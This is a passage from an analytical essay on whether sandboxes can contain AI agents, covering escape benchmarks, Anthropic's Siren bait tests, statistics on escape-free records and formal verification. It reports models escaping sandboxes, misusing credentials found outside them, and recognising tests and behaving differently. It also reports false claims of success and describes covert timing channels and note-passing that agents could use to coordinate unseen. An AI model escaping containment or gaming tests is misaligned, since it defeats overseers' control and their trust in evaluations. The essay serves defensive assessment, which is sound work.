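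The early scores went out of date within two months. Marchand and colleagues then tested newer models with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. The public tasks are now too easy to rank the strongest models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5, and has built at least three later versions of Mythos.

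Mythos Preview failed in 14 of its roughly 90 runs, and in all 14 the sandbox had crashed under the attack. Crashes also accounted for between 47% and 65% of the failures of the other new models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5. Marchand and colleagues score a crash as a failure to escape because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's run. This reasoning has some support, since responders at OpenAI recognised the compromise of the package store in July only after agents had knocked it offline. The rule suits scoring models, but it is a poor way to grade a sandbox, because a sandbox that crashes during an attack has not withstood it, and a slightly more careful attacker might have escaped.

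### An ordinary virtual machine

SandboxEscapeBench leaves out attacks on the hypervisor, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary virtual machine can contain a model with strong hacking skills. This matters to developers who follow the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends hypervisor isolation as a bare minimum. In September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier drew attention to a test that suggests an ordinary virtual machine can't contain such a model.

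Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes a tester who had GPT-5.6-Cyber try to escape an off-the-shelf virtual machine. The model escaped repeatedly, confirming the tester's suspicion that it would. The tester concluded that such a machine exposes too much attack surface to contain a modern agent. Even a harmless-looking feature such as a display adds code that an attacker can exploit.

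One reader of the blog quoted a passage about Firecracker, a virtualisation system that its makers built for security, with few features. The agent froze the machine through Linux kernel flaws that already had fixes, but it did not escape. The tester thought it might have escaped with more time. Another reader cited a maintainer of QEMU, a program that imitates a computer's hardware, on one of the flaws the agent had found. The flaw was in a feature that only Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 needed, and the maintainer thought the project should retire that feature.

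These passages contain verdicts but no counts, and two of them come from a comment thread. They are still enough to refute the claim that any virtual machine is sufficient, because that takes only one successful escape. They support Firecracker much more weakly, because they show only that one agent failed to escape in the time one tester allowed. For the invented cluster, "each container runs in a virtual machine" would be too vague to earn host isolation a grade of Strong. The developer would have to name the virtual machine, list the features removed from it, and say which model had attacked it and for how long.

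### What a tester's silence is worth

If a model escapes during a test, the tested configuration is escapable. A test without an escape is harder to interpret, because the sandbox may have no flaw or the tester may have missed one. SandboxEscapeBench measures only how well a model finds and exploits flaws, since its designers made sure that each sandbox had one. A model that solves all 18 tasks will probably notice a similar misconfiguration in a real sandbox, but its score is no evidence about whether a patched and well-configured sandbox contains a zero-day.

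The score also doesn't measure how well the model would find a zero-day, a flaw that is not yet publicly known. Every planted flaw has public write-ups, and models can recall some of their training data. In one of the unplanned escapes, the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled a publicly known default key. Finding the flaw can also be a large part of the difficulty. When Marchand and colleagues told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which weakness to look for, both did far better at small budgets. A model looking for a zero-day would have no such hint and no write-up to recall. Marchand and colleagues deliberately excluded zero-days because a fixed set of known flaws allows a controlled comparison between models.

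A model may also fail to escape because it does not try hard enough. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of its attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have made it a less skilled agent. Reluctance is another possible cause. In their transcripts, GPT-5.2 refused 4 of the 18 tasks at the outset, used refusal language in about 46% of its runs, and stopped working before its budget ran out in 92% of its failures. Opus 4.5 never stopped early. Someone who tested a sandbox with GPT-5.2 alone would have mistaken some of that reluctance for evidence that the sandbox was secure.

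Testers can reduce this error by reading how each failed run ended and discarding those in which the model gave up. They can also use a version of the model without its usual safety training. Anthropic sometimes tests such "helpful-only" versions, although it did not use them in the July incidents. Testers cannot always rely on a model's own account of its success. DeepSeek-R1 claimed to have escaped in 87% of the runs it failed.

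Planted flaws are most useful for measuring the tester. Software engineers have long used this technique, known as error seeding, to estimate how many faults their reviewers miss. Suppose the developer of the invented cluster plants 20 flaws in copies of its configurations and has the strongest model available to it attack them. The model finds 16, a detection rate of 80%, but with only 20 flaws in the test, the true rate for flaws like these could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. The model then attacks the real configurations and finds no flaws.

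What that silence is worth depends on how likely a flaw was to begin with. Let p be the chance, before the test, that a configuration has a flaw, and d the chance that the tester finds a flaw that is there. After a test that finds nothing, the chance that the configuration still has a flaw is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If p is 30% and d is 80%, the answer is about 8%. The test has reduced the probability of a flaw by almost three quarters, but about four of the cluster's 50 configurations would still have one.

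The detection rate d is lower for flaws unlike the planted ones, and usually nobody knows by how much. If d is 20%, a test that finds nothing lowers the chance that such a flaw remains only from 30% to 26%. If the tester cannot find such flaws at all, the chance stays at 30%. An average detection rate hides these differences. GPT-5 broke out in half of its attempts across SandboxEscapeBench but in none at the two hardest levels. If it had found nothing in a real sandbox, that would have been fair evidence against an obvious misconfiguration but almost no evidence against a subtle kernel flaw.

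Developers can narrow the gap by planting flaws they invented themselves, or flaws that became public after the model's training ended. The tester should also have the same resources as the attacker in the threat model. Marchand and colleagues gave single agents five attempts at a task, with simple tools and no shared memory. The invented cluster averages 100,000 runs per configuration each month, and its threat model allows one run to learn from another. An 80% detection rate measured on isolated agents may therefore underestimate what a collective could find, in which case attackers would find more flaws than the testers did.

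### Whether a model will use the way out

Evidence about what models can do has become less reassuring with every new model, so it is more important to know what they do when they find a way out. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports Anthropic's attempt to measure this. Siren gives a Claude model a routine task in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness, and places something outside the sandbox that would help with the task.

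Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that Anthropic built 26 such sandboxes, from light separation between processes to full virtual machines. Anthropic made each sandbox's weakness easy to find so that the result would depend more on the model's choice than on its skill. An important file, a credential or a service that imitates the internet sits outside the sandbox, and some tasks can't be finished without reaching it. The prompts may stress urgency or ask the model to search thoroughly, but AI judges discarded any that gave permission to leave. Combinations of these elements make more than 1,700 scenarios, all run inside a second sandbox with no connection to the outside.

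Siren records separately whether the model reached outside, whether it used the bait, and whether it used the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. Reaching outside includes looking around or trying to gain access. Anthropic's four newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Misaligned use occurred in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios for these four, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. All six models ran without the safeguards that protect released products.

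A developer worried about harm would look at the rates of misaligned use. But the claim about the invented cluster was that a run would almost never reach a system without permission, so a model that looks through the host's files has failed even if it then leaves them alone. Measured by unauthorized access, the newest models still fail in a fifth to a third of these scenarios.

*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) also reports a separate evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of them, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. These rates include all use of outside material, misaligned or not, so they should not be mixed with either of Siren's rates above, although they also fall.

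Pressure seems to have had little effect on whether the models reached outside the sandbox. Faisal reports that removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly and list what it had checked, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case of misuse in which the agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and runs a command with it, treating this as allowed by the task. Much of the behaviour thus looks like a broad reading of vague instructions, which developers can make more specific.

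Anthropic tried several remedies:

| Addition | Reaching outside | Misaligned use |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the sandbox and six rules | 68% to 96% less often; about 2% of scenarios or fewer for the newest models, almost a quarter for Mythos 5 | Not given separately |
| A tool for reporting a flaw in the sandbox | 7 to 33 percentage points lower | Not given separately |
| The reporting tool, plus one that shows whether another model has already reported the flaw | 1.1% to 10% of scenarios for the newest models | Not given separately |
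| Rules, reporting and a filter that checks each command before it runs | 0% to 3.7% of scenarios | 0% in five models, 0.1% in Mythos 5 |

The rules are easy to add, so a developer would have little reason to leave them out. One rule tells the model to stop and say so when the task needs something it has not received, and the reporting tool lets it do that. The results for the combination should be treated more cautiously because Anthropic tuned the filter on the same scenarios it used to test it, and acknowledges that the filter may do worse on new ones. Anthropic also says that none of these measures replaces repairing the sandbox, and that Siren's rates do not estimate how often models reach outside the sandbox in real use.

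### May good behaviour count as a layer of protection?

There is a serious case for counting a model's restraint, because it could protect against the flaws that escape tests are worst at finding. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), Kaviani told Wired that models will keep finding zero-days even as companies strengthen their systems. A developer cannot patch a flaw it does not know about, but a model that finds the flaw and leaves it alone does no damage through it.

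Suppose that in the invented cluster an unnoticed way out is available in one run in 10,000, or 500 runs a month. If the models behaved as the newest ones did in Siren, they would reach outside in between 105 and 160 of those runs and misuse what they found in between three and eight. All the remedies together might reduce the number of runs reaching outside to between zero and about 18 a month. These figures may well be too high, because real work is probably less tempting than Siren's scenarios. But the developer allowed for only one failure a year, and even a large improvement in behaviour leaves the cluster far from meeting that limit unless ways out are already very rare.

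Good behaviour can also fail in many runs at once, because all the runs of a model share the same weights. A task or prompt that causes one run to misbehave can do the same to thousands, much as hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the July attack. Evidence about behaviour also becomes outdated with each new version. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in misaligned use to training that discourages models from crossing boundaries, but says that this does not fully explain the result for Mythos 5.2. Without a full explanation, a developer has little basis for promising that an improvement will survive the next round of training.

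Siren's tasks are routine, but the worst incidents of 2026 happened in hacking tests, where the prompt tells the model to break into things. The Claude models that attacked real companies had their normal safety training. Low misuse rates in system administration are therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves when it is told to attack something.

It therefore seems reasonable to count good behaviour when estimating how often the cluster's monitor will have something to stop. But good behaviour should not count as evidence for the five sub-claims about prevention, because their threat model is an AI that is trying to get out.

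### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, which also weakens propensity evidence. In Siren, according to Clubic, the four newest models voiced this suspicion in 43% to 67% of scenarios, and the two older ones in 29% and 36%. The models that misused the bait least were also the most suspicious. Anthropic does not know whether they held back because they suspected a test or because of their training.

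UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-release tests, that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The underlying paper, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. OpenAI has also found that models recognise tests more readily with each generation, so an environment realistic enough for one model may look artificial to the next.

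Evidence from 2025 suggested that models looked better behaved than they were because they suspected they were being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, discusses an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed some of the internal features that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to represent fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Anthropic declined to report full results from one set of alignment tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised them as tests, according to a passage reproduced on Simon Willison’s Weblog.

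Newer evidence suggests the opposite. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models heed warnings and compared the results with the same models' behavior in similar situations from real use of OpenAI's coding agent. The models voiced suspicion that they were being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases and in 5% to 24% of the real ones. Yet they heeded warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test.

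The models' success depended on what they thought the test was for. Those that guessed correctly succeeded in 61% of attempts, while those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions succeeded in 23%. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately. According to the Russian article *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), O'Rahilly has similarly observed that in other Anthropic experiments, Claude sometimes kept to its limits better when it thought the situation was real.

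So a developer can't correct for suspicion simply by discounting its results, because the error may go in either direction. But Siren's figures limit how much voiced suspicion can explain. Suppose it explained all the differences between models: they never misuse the bait when they voice suspicion, and otherwise all misuse it at the same rate. To reach its overall rate of 25.8%, Mythos 5 would have to misuse the bait in 36% to 40% of the scenarios where it voiced no suspicion. Sonnet 5.5 voiced no suspicion in a third of its scenarios, so its overall rate should be about 12% or 13%, but it was at most 1.6%. Something else must have changed too, either the models' dispositions or their tendency to suspect a test without writing it down. Anthropic thought unspoken suspicion likely in Haiku 4.5, and counting written remarks can't rule it out.

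More realistic tests would help, but safety tests are the hardest to make realistic. UK AISI found that models could not reliably tell ordinary coding tasks in its test system from real ones, but that scenarios designed to test safety remained somewhat recognisable. Sandboxes also contain clues. In another UK AISI experiment, an agent used traces in its environment to work out an employee's full name, the institute's cloud provider and a chronology of the institute's research. Each time staff hardened the sandbox, the agent found new ways to recover the same information.

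Comparison with real use, as in Hsu and Arnesen's study, is a better check. A developer could do the same for sandboxes by counting, for every misconfiguration it discovers, how often the model noticed the way out and how often it took it. Irregular's estimate of fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations is a crude figure of this kind. It divides by all the simulations, including those in which the model never noticed that a real company was within reach, so the rate among simulations in which the model did notice could be far higher.

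## How much does a record without escapes prove?

Most of what a developer knows about a sandbox comes from ordinary use. The invented cluster completes 5 million runs a month, far more than testers could stage, and if none of them escapes, the developer will want to count that as evidence that the sandbox is secure. Statistics can quantify that evidence if each run has the same chance of escape, independent of the others, but most of the difficulty lies in whether that condition holds.

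### The rule of three

Suppose that each run escapes with probability p, whatever happens in the other runs. The chance that n runs all stay inside is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean runs, the developer can ask how high p could be before such a record became surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance of 5%, so the developer solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the 95% upper bound on the escape rate after n clean runs is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. The same arithmetic applies to runs that leave by an open path. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety tests of AI models and credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalised it in 1983.

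An average configuration in the cluster has 100,000 runs a month. Even if none of them produces an escape, the escape rate could still be 3 in 100,000, which means up to 150 expected escapes a month across the cluster's 5 million runs. Kaur calculates that a failure with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100,000 trials. In the cluster, that rate would mean 50 escapes a month.

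The developer made a much stronger claim, that at most one run in 60 million would fail. By the rule of three, supporting that claim takes 180 million runs without a failure. That is three years of operation, but the claim covers only the next twelve months.

### Escapes that nobody saw

A clean record shows only that the monitor caught no escapes. If the monitor catches a share r of escapes, the chance that a run produces a recorded escape is p × r. The rule of three limits that product to 3/n, so the upper bound on the escape rate p is 3/(n × r). With r = 0.8, the bound of 150 escapes a month rises to about 188.

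That is a small correction, but it depends on knowing r. The developer can estimate r with staged escapes, which have the same limits as planted flaws. If the monitor catches 80% of clumsy escapes but only 10% of quiet ones, the same clean record is consistent with 1,500 quiet escapes a month. Even a deliberate search can miss cases, as Anthropic's first review of 141,006 runs did. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) accepts this kind of statistics only where failure detection is perfect, including for failures that other failures hide.

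A record without escapes also proves less when it lacks detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) find that if a record counts a safety monitor's errors without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers, even an assessor who reads it cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A sandbox log that marks each run only "no incident" has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show whether the model never tried to escape, tried and failed, or escaped while the monitor was off.

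### Runs that share a fault

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but runs in the same configuration are not independent, because a wrong network rule opens a path for every run that uses it. For mistakes of this kind, each configuration counts as one trial, however many runs it has had. Fifty configurations with no escapes give a 95% upper bound of about 6% on the share that are faulty. Strictly, this bounds how often the developer's process produces a faulty configuration, so it applies best to the next one written. For the 50 already in use, a direct connection test is better evidence than any number of runs without an escape.

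All 50 configurations share the same package store, so together they count as only one trial of it. One trial without a failure rules out only failure rates above 95%.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false alarms in a test involving 20 physical components. It counted each component as one trial, which gave an upper bound of 13.9% on the false alarm rate. Splitting the same data more finely gave 54 clean cases and a bound of 5.4%. A developer who reports a bound therefore has to say what it counted as a trial.

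Many faults fall between these extremes, affecting some runs in a configuration more than others. Survey statisticians handle this with a correction that Kaur recommends for AI tests. If runs come in groups of m, and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then n runs carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the cluster m is 100,000. Even with ρ at only 0.01, a month's 5 million runs are worth about 5,000. The bound for a clean month across the whole cluster rises from 3 escapes a month to about 3,000. Extra runs in the same 50 configurations barely help, since the effective number can never exceed 50/ρ. Kaur warns that the correction is a rough approximation, and nobody knows ρ for a real cluster, but the direction of the error is clear.

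### A billion hours

Aviation engineers encountered the limits of failure-free records decades ago. Civil aircraft are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, according to Ladkin and Littlewood's formula, which applies the rule of three to operating hours.

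In 1993, Butler and Finelli worked through a similar case at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a tester would wait an average of over a million years to see one copy fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies. Multiplying the failure rates of several layers gives a very low estimated failure rate with much less testing, but the estimate is valid only if the layers fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that feasible testing could not establish this independence at such low rates.

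Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the problem as a forecast. For an observer who begins with no opinion about a system and sees it run for a time t₀ without failure, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a thousand clean hours, the chance that the next thousand will also be clean is one half. For the cluster, one clean month gives an even chance that the next month will be clean and a 1 in 13 chance that the next twelve all will be. An observer who wants a better forecast must wait longer or start with some reason to trust the system.

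Sandbox runs are cheaper than aircraft tests, and a large developer could complete 180 million of them. When Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they observed that once engineers can simulate enormous numbers of tests, the remaining doubts are about the test equipment and whether it detects failures. They also denied ever having set a fixed ceiling on what testing could show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. For the cluster, detection problems and shared faults limit what testing can show long before the number of runs does.

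### What a prior belief can add

The rule of three means that if the escape rate were above the bound, a record with no escapes would occur less than 5% of the time. That is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. To get a probability for the rate itself, an assessor has to use Bayesian inference, which assigns a starting probability to every possible escape rate and revises these as runs accumulate. The objection is that nobody can honestly assign those starting probabilities.

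Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied one version to self-driving cars, and Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain how it works. The assessor states a single belief: with probability θ, the failure rate is no higher than some goal ε, which is stricter than the bound b that the assessor wants to demonstrate. Many complete sets of starting probabilities fit that statement. The method picks the one that makes a clean record least reassuring, which puts probability θ exactly at ε and everything else at b. After n clean runs, the assessor's confidence that the rate is below b is then at least

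θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

For the cluster, let b be the claimed one in 60 million and let ε be ten times stricter, at one in 600 million. The table shows how many runs without an escape are needed for 95% confidence in the claim, assuming the runs are independent.

| Initial belief that the cluster meets the stricter goal | Clean runs needed | Time at 5 million a month |
|---|---|---|
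| 10% | 343 million | 5.7 years |
| 50% | 196 million | 3.3 years |
| 75% | 123 million | 2 years |
| 90% | 50 million | 10 months |

An assessor whose initial belief is already 95% needs no runs. The method can greatly reduce the number of runs needed, but most of that reduction comes from the initial belief, so the developer has to justify it with evidence from outside the record. Zhao and colleagues saw large gains only where a car's design gave strong grounds to expect safety before road testing, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) repeats that condition. For a sandbox, the grounds might include a simple design and escape tests by a model that had already found planted flaws. A developer whose own agents had compromised its package store twice in one summer would struggle to justify an initial belief of 90%.

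How conservative an estimate is also depends on the method's inputs. In an example from *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), an assessor wants 99% confidence that a program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. If the assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the program must first handle 4,602 demands without failure. If the assessor commits to only a few features of that starting belief and assumes the worst about the rest, the number rises to between about 39,000 and 47,000.

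Salako and Zhao then drop the assumption that runs are independent. If the assessor thinks it even slightly possible that outcomes tend to repeat, a growing clean record raises confidence for a while and then lowers it. A good but imperfect system should eventually fail, so a very long run of successes starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that failures are going unnoticed. If the assessor also thinks the system may be entirely free of faults, confidence does not collapse in this way, but it never reaches certainty. For an assessor who starts with a 70% belief that the system is faultless and a 10% belief that outcomes tend to repeat, Salako and Zhao's formula caps confidence at about 87.5%, however long the record.

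### An attacker that searches

All this mathematics comes from the study of accidents. Ladkin and Littlewood list what it requires: a constant probability of failure, future inputs with exactly the same distribution as past ones, and a known starting state for each run. An attacker can violate all three conditions. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. Ordinary users never enter this mode, so the operating record contains no failures from it, but a malicious insider who knew the right input could make the software fail almost continually. A zero-day in a sandbox is similar. The record may show no escapes for years, but once a model finds the flaw, the escape rate may be close to one in runs where the model knows about it.

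Learning between runs further weakens the evidence from a record without escapes. OpenAI's agents left one another notes, so their chance of getting out rose as the evaluation went on. Kaur's rule for human attackers, which also fits this case, counts an expert's hundred attempts as one trial if each is informed by the last. A new trial must start with nothing carried over. After five such trials without an escape, the upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is still 45%.

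Still, a strong attack campaign that fails can be much better evidence of safety than a long period without escapes. Kaur considers a campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. It would take about 4,400 passive test prompts, all without a failure, to lower the odds as much, if an unsafe system failed on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on one in 2,000. The figures are illustrative, but they are a reason to put effort into stronger attacks rather than wait for more months without an escape.

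A record without escapes also may not carry over to new models. Claude Mythos Preview escaped the SandboxEscapeBench containers that had held GPT-5, so the earlier clean results did not predict what the newer model could do. An adversary might also deliberately wait until an assessment is over. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a clean assessment cannot bound what happens after a system receives a certificate that cannot be revoked, though continued monitoring can restore a bound if the certificate can be withdrawn.

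Operating records can be useful evidence even about a capable model. If the model's weights, the configuration and the mix of tasks stay fixed, and runs cannot pass anything to one another, each run is a fresh draw from the same process, and the escape rate already reflects how cunning the model is. The record then supports a fair bound on the escape rate for that model, doing those tasks, in that sandbox. Ruling out a high rate takes relatively few trials. By Kaur's figures, 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a rate of 1%.

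### When to restart the count

The same conditions determine when a record stops applying. *Safety Case Templates* says that testing a self-driving car supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested, and that each new version needs some testing of its own. For a sandbox, the developer should restart the count after a change to the model, the configuration or a shared service. A change in the tasks matters too, because a record built on easier work would have been a poor guide to ExploitGym's never-solved tasks. If runs turn out to have been communicating, the count was wrong from the start. A change to one configuration resets only that configuration's count, but an update to the package store resets the evidence on shared services for all 50 configurations.

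A record without escapes is harder to interpret for training, because each update to the weights changes the model. A clean month of training reflects an average over many slightly different models, most of them weaker than the one that will run next.

Repairing the flaw that allowed an escape can introduce a new fault, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993, and only further operation without failure will show that it did not. In a 2025 paper, Salako and Muhammad cite an earlier result that keeping the failure in the record and assuming the repair changed nothing is more cautious than starting a new record. In their example, the assessor who needed 4,602 demands without a failure needs 9,229 in total after one failure. For the cluster, one escape raises the multiplier in the rule of three from 3 to about 4.7, so the developer would need roughly 285 million runs instead of 180 million.

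Some of the record may still apply after the sandbox or model changes. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point to methods for applying evidence from an old version to a new one if engineers can argue that the new version is at least as safe. That argument may work for a sandbox with a feature removed, but it fails for a new model, because a more capable model is a stronger attacker. They also cite work on staged deployment, in which operators start small and expand as safe experience accumulates. Staging limits the damage from an early failure, but operators have to repeat it for each new model.

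If the developer changes models every five months, the cluster's record restarts each time and never exceeds 25 million runs. That is too few to support the claim of at most one escape a year. Even with perfect detection and independent runs, it only supports an upper bound of about seven. To reach 95% confidence in the claim by the conservative Bayesian method, the developer would have to be about 93% confident before the first run that the cluster met the stricter goal.

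## Can isolation be proved instead of tested?

A clean record has to start again whenever the AI model changes, but a mathematical proof may still hold because it can cover every program that could run inside a sandbox, including programs that a more capable AI model will write later. In this technique, called formal verification, engineers write a mathematical model of a system, state a property that the system should have, and construct a proof that a computer checks step by step. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that testing tries only some of the states and inputs a system can meet, whereas a proof covers all of those in the mathematical model. The proof applies to the real machine only as far as the machine behaves the way the mathematical model does.

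A proof assistant is software that checks the steps of a proof. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* describes a design in which only a small part of the program can create a theorem, so a mistake elsewhere in the program can't let a false one through. Anyone relying on the result therefore doesn't need to read the proof or know who wrote it, but they do need to read the property that was proved and the list of assumptions.

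### The seL4 microkernel

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is a kernel that does only a few jobs, such as managing memory and passing messages. Drivers, file systems and network software run outside it as ordinary programs. *PROMISE* (2026) credits the project with the first machine-checked proof that a complete general-purpose kernel meets its specification. The proof, finished in 2009, covered about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly 20 person-years, including nine spent on tools and libraries.

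A kernel can match its specification and still leak data if the specification allows the leak. The researchers therefore also proved that a program cannot alter data (integrity) or learn it (confidentiality) without permission.

The usual mathematical definition of "cannot learn" is noninterference. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains it with two small machines, each with one public and one private register. The public registers match but the private ones may differ, so an observer who sees only the public registers can't tell the machines apart. Both machines then run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private register holds a certain value. The public registers may now differ, and if they do, the observer learns something about the private values. A system has noninterference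 if no step ever makes two indistinguishable machines distinguishable.

The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group behind the kernel, says an automatic tool now verifies the compiled program, which removes the need to trust the compiler as long as it optimises only moderately. Most of the other assumptions remain. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists correct handling of caches and address translation, and hardware that nobody has tampered with and that stays within its operating conditions. Engineers have reviewed the unproved low-level code by hand. The seL4 project advises sceptics to worry about the assumptions before the proof, and warns that some properties hold only on certain processors and configurations.

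The assumption most likely to matter to a sandbox operator is that the system is configured correctly. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, cautions that downloading seL4 doesn't provide a verified kernel, and that a system built on a verified kernel doesn't necessarily enforce isolation. Someone still has to assign the right permissions at start-up. Boyton, in *Secure architectures on a verified microkernel*, calls writing that start-up code by hand tedious and error-prone, and presents a verified program that sets up the system from a formal description of the desired starting state. This prevents mistakes in implementing the description. But if a misunderstanding with a contractor, like the one Anthropic had, leads the description to grant a sandbox internet access, the verified program will grant it.

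### Covert channels

Programs can also communicate through covert channels, which are mechanisms that nobody built for communication. The two main kinds are storage channels and timing channels. In a storage channel, the sender changes something that the receiver can detect, for instance by filling a table in the kernel so that the receiver's next request fails. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes. One program might send one bit at a time by either filling the processor's cache, a small fast memory, or leaving it alone, while another program on the same processor core times its own memory reads to find out which.

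Trustworthy Systems states that the seL4 proof covers all storage channels inside the kernel but no timing channels. The proof excludes timing channels because its model leaves out caches and so can't represent leaks through them. A more detailed model would help only up to a point, since modern processors are so complex that reasoning about isolation within a single core is very hard.

Timing channels threaten two sub-claims about the invented cluster. Two runs on one core could exchange messages, and a run might infer a credential that other software on the same core was using. Neither would get a run onto the internet unless the recipient of the message already had internet access. Agents have had little reason to use such slow methods while they could leave notes in a package store. If a developer blocks those notes, the next route agents use will probably be less convenient and harder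 to detect. Copies of one model may also agree on a code for their messages more easily than unrelated parties would.

The practical defence is to share less hardware. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a policy of limiting how much customers share critical resources, even where nobody has yet demonstrated a practical attack. On the cluster, this policy would keep different runs from sharing a core or its nearest caches, which would leave some capacity idle.

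### A proved kernel and an unproved package store

Even if OpenAI had run every sandbox on a formally verified kernel and let the sandboxes contact only the package store, the agents would still have reached the internet in May. They sent messages to the store, which then used its own network access. The kernel would have been supposed to deliver those messages, so the proof about it would still have held.

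In this situation, Andronick advises verifying the critical components as well. A full package store is a poor candidate because it interprets many file formats, manages accounts and fetches software from outside, and engineers would have to specify all of that before proving any of it. Shrinking the store first is easier. A server that returns files from a fixed list, accepts no uploads and has no outbound connection could be specified in perhaps a page. The developer could also attach a read-only disk of packages to each sandbox, which would leave no shared store to attack, although the sandbox would still access the disk through the hypervisor.

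The drawback is that a package missing from the disk stays missing until someone builds a new disk. A missing file set off the first attack on OpenAI's store, so a smaller store can also make attacks on the rest of the boundary more likely. The developer would have to check that each task can be finished with what the disk holds, or at least give the model a way to report that it can't.

### Verified hypervisors in the cloud

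The cluster's agents need a shell, Python and a browser, all built to run on Linux. Few developers will rewrite these tools for a microkernel. A verified hypervisor is more useful because it can run unmodified Linux.

Amazon has redesigned its hypervisor so that isolation can be proved, at least in part. The hypervisor had been too complex to prove because it handled scheduling, device drivers and business rules as well as isolation. The engineers moved the isolation code into a small separate program, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The rest of the hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created and when they run, but it can no longer access customers' memory directly. It must go through the engine to reach anything that belongs to a virtual machine, and the engine checks each request. Amazon Science traces this design to the separation kernel, a term coined in 1981 by John Rushby,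 later a co-author of *Assurance 2.0*.

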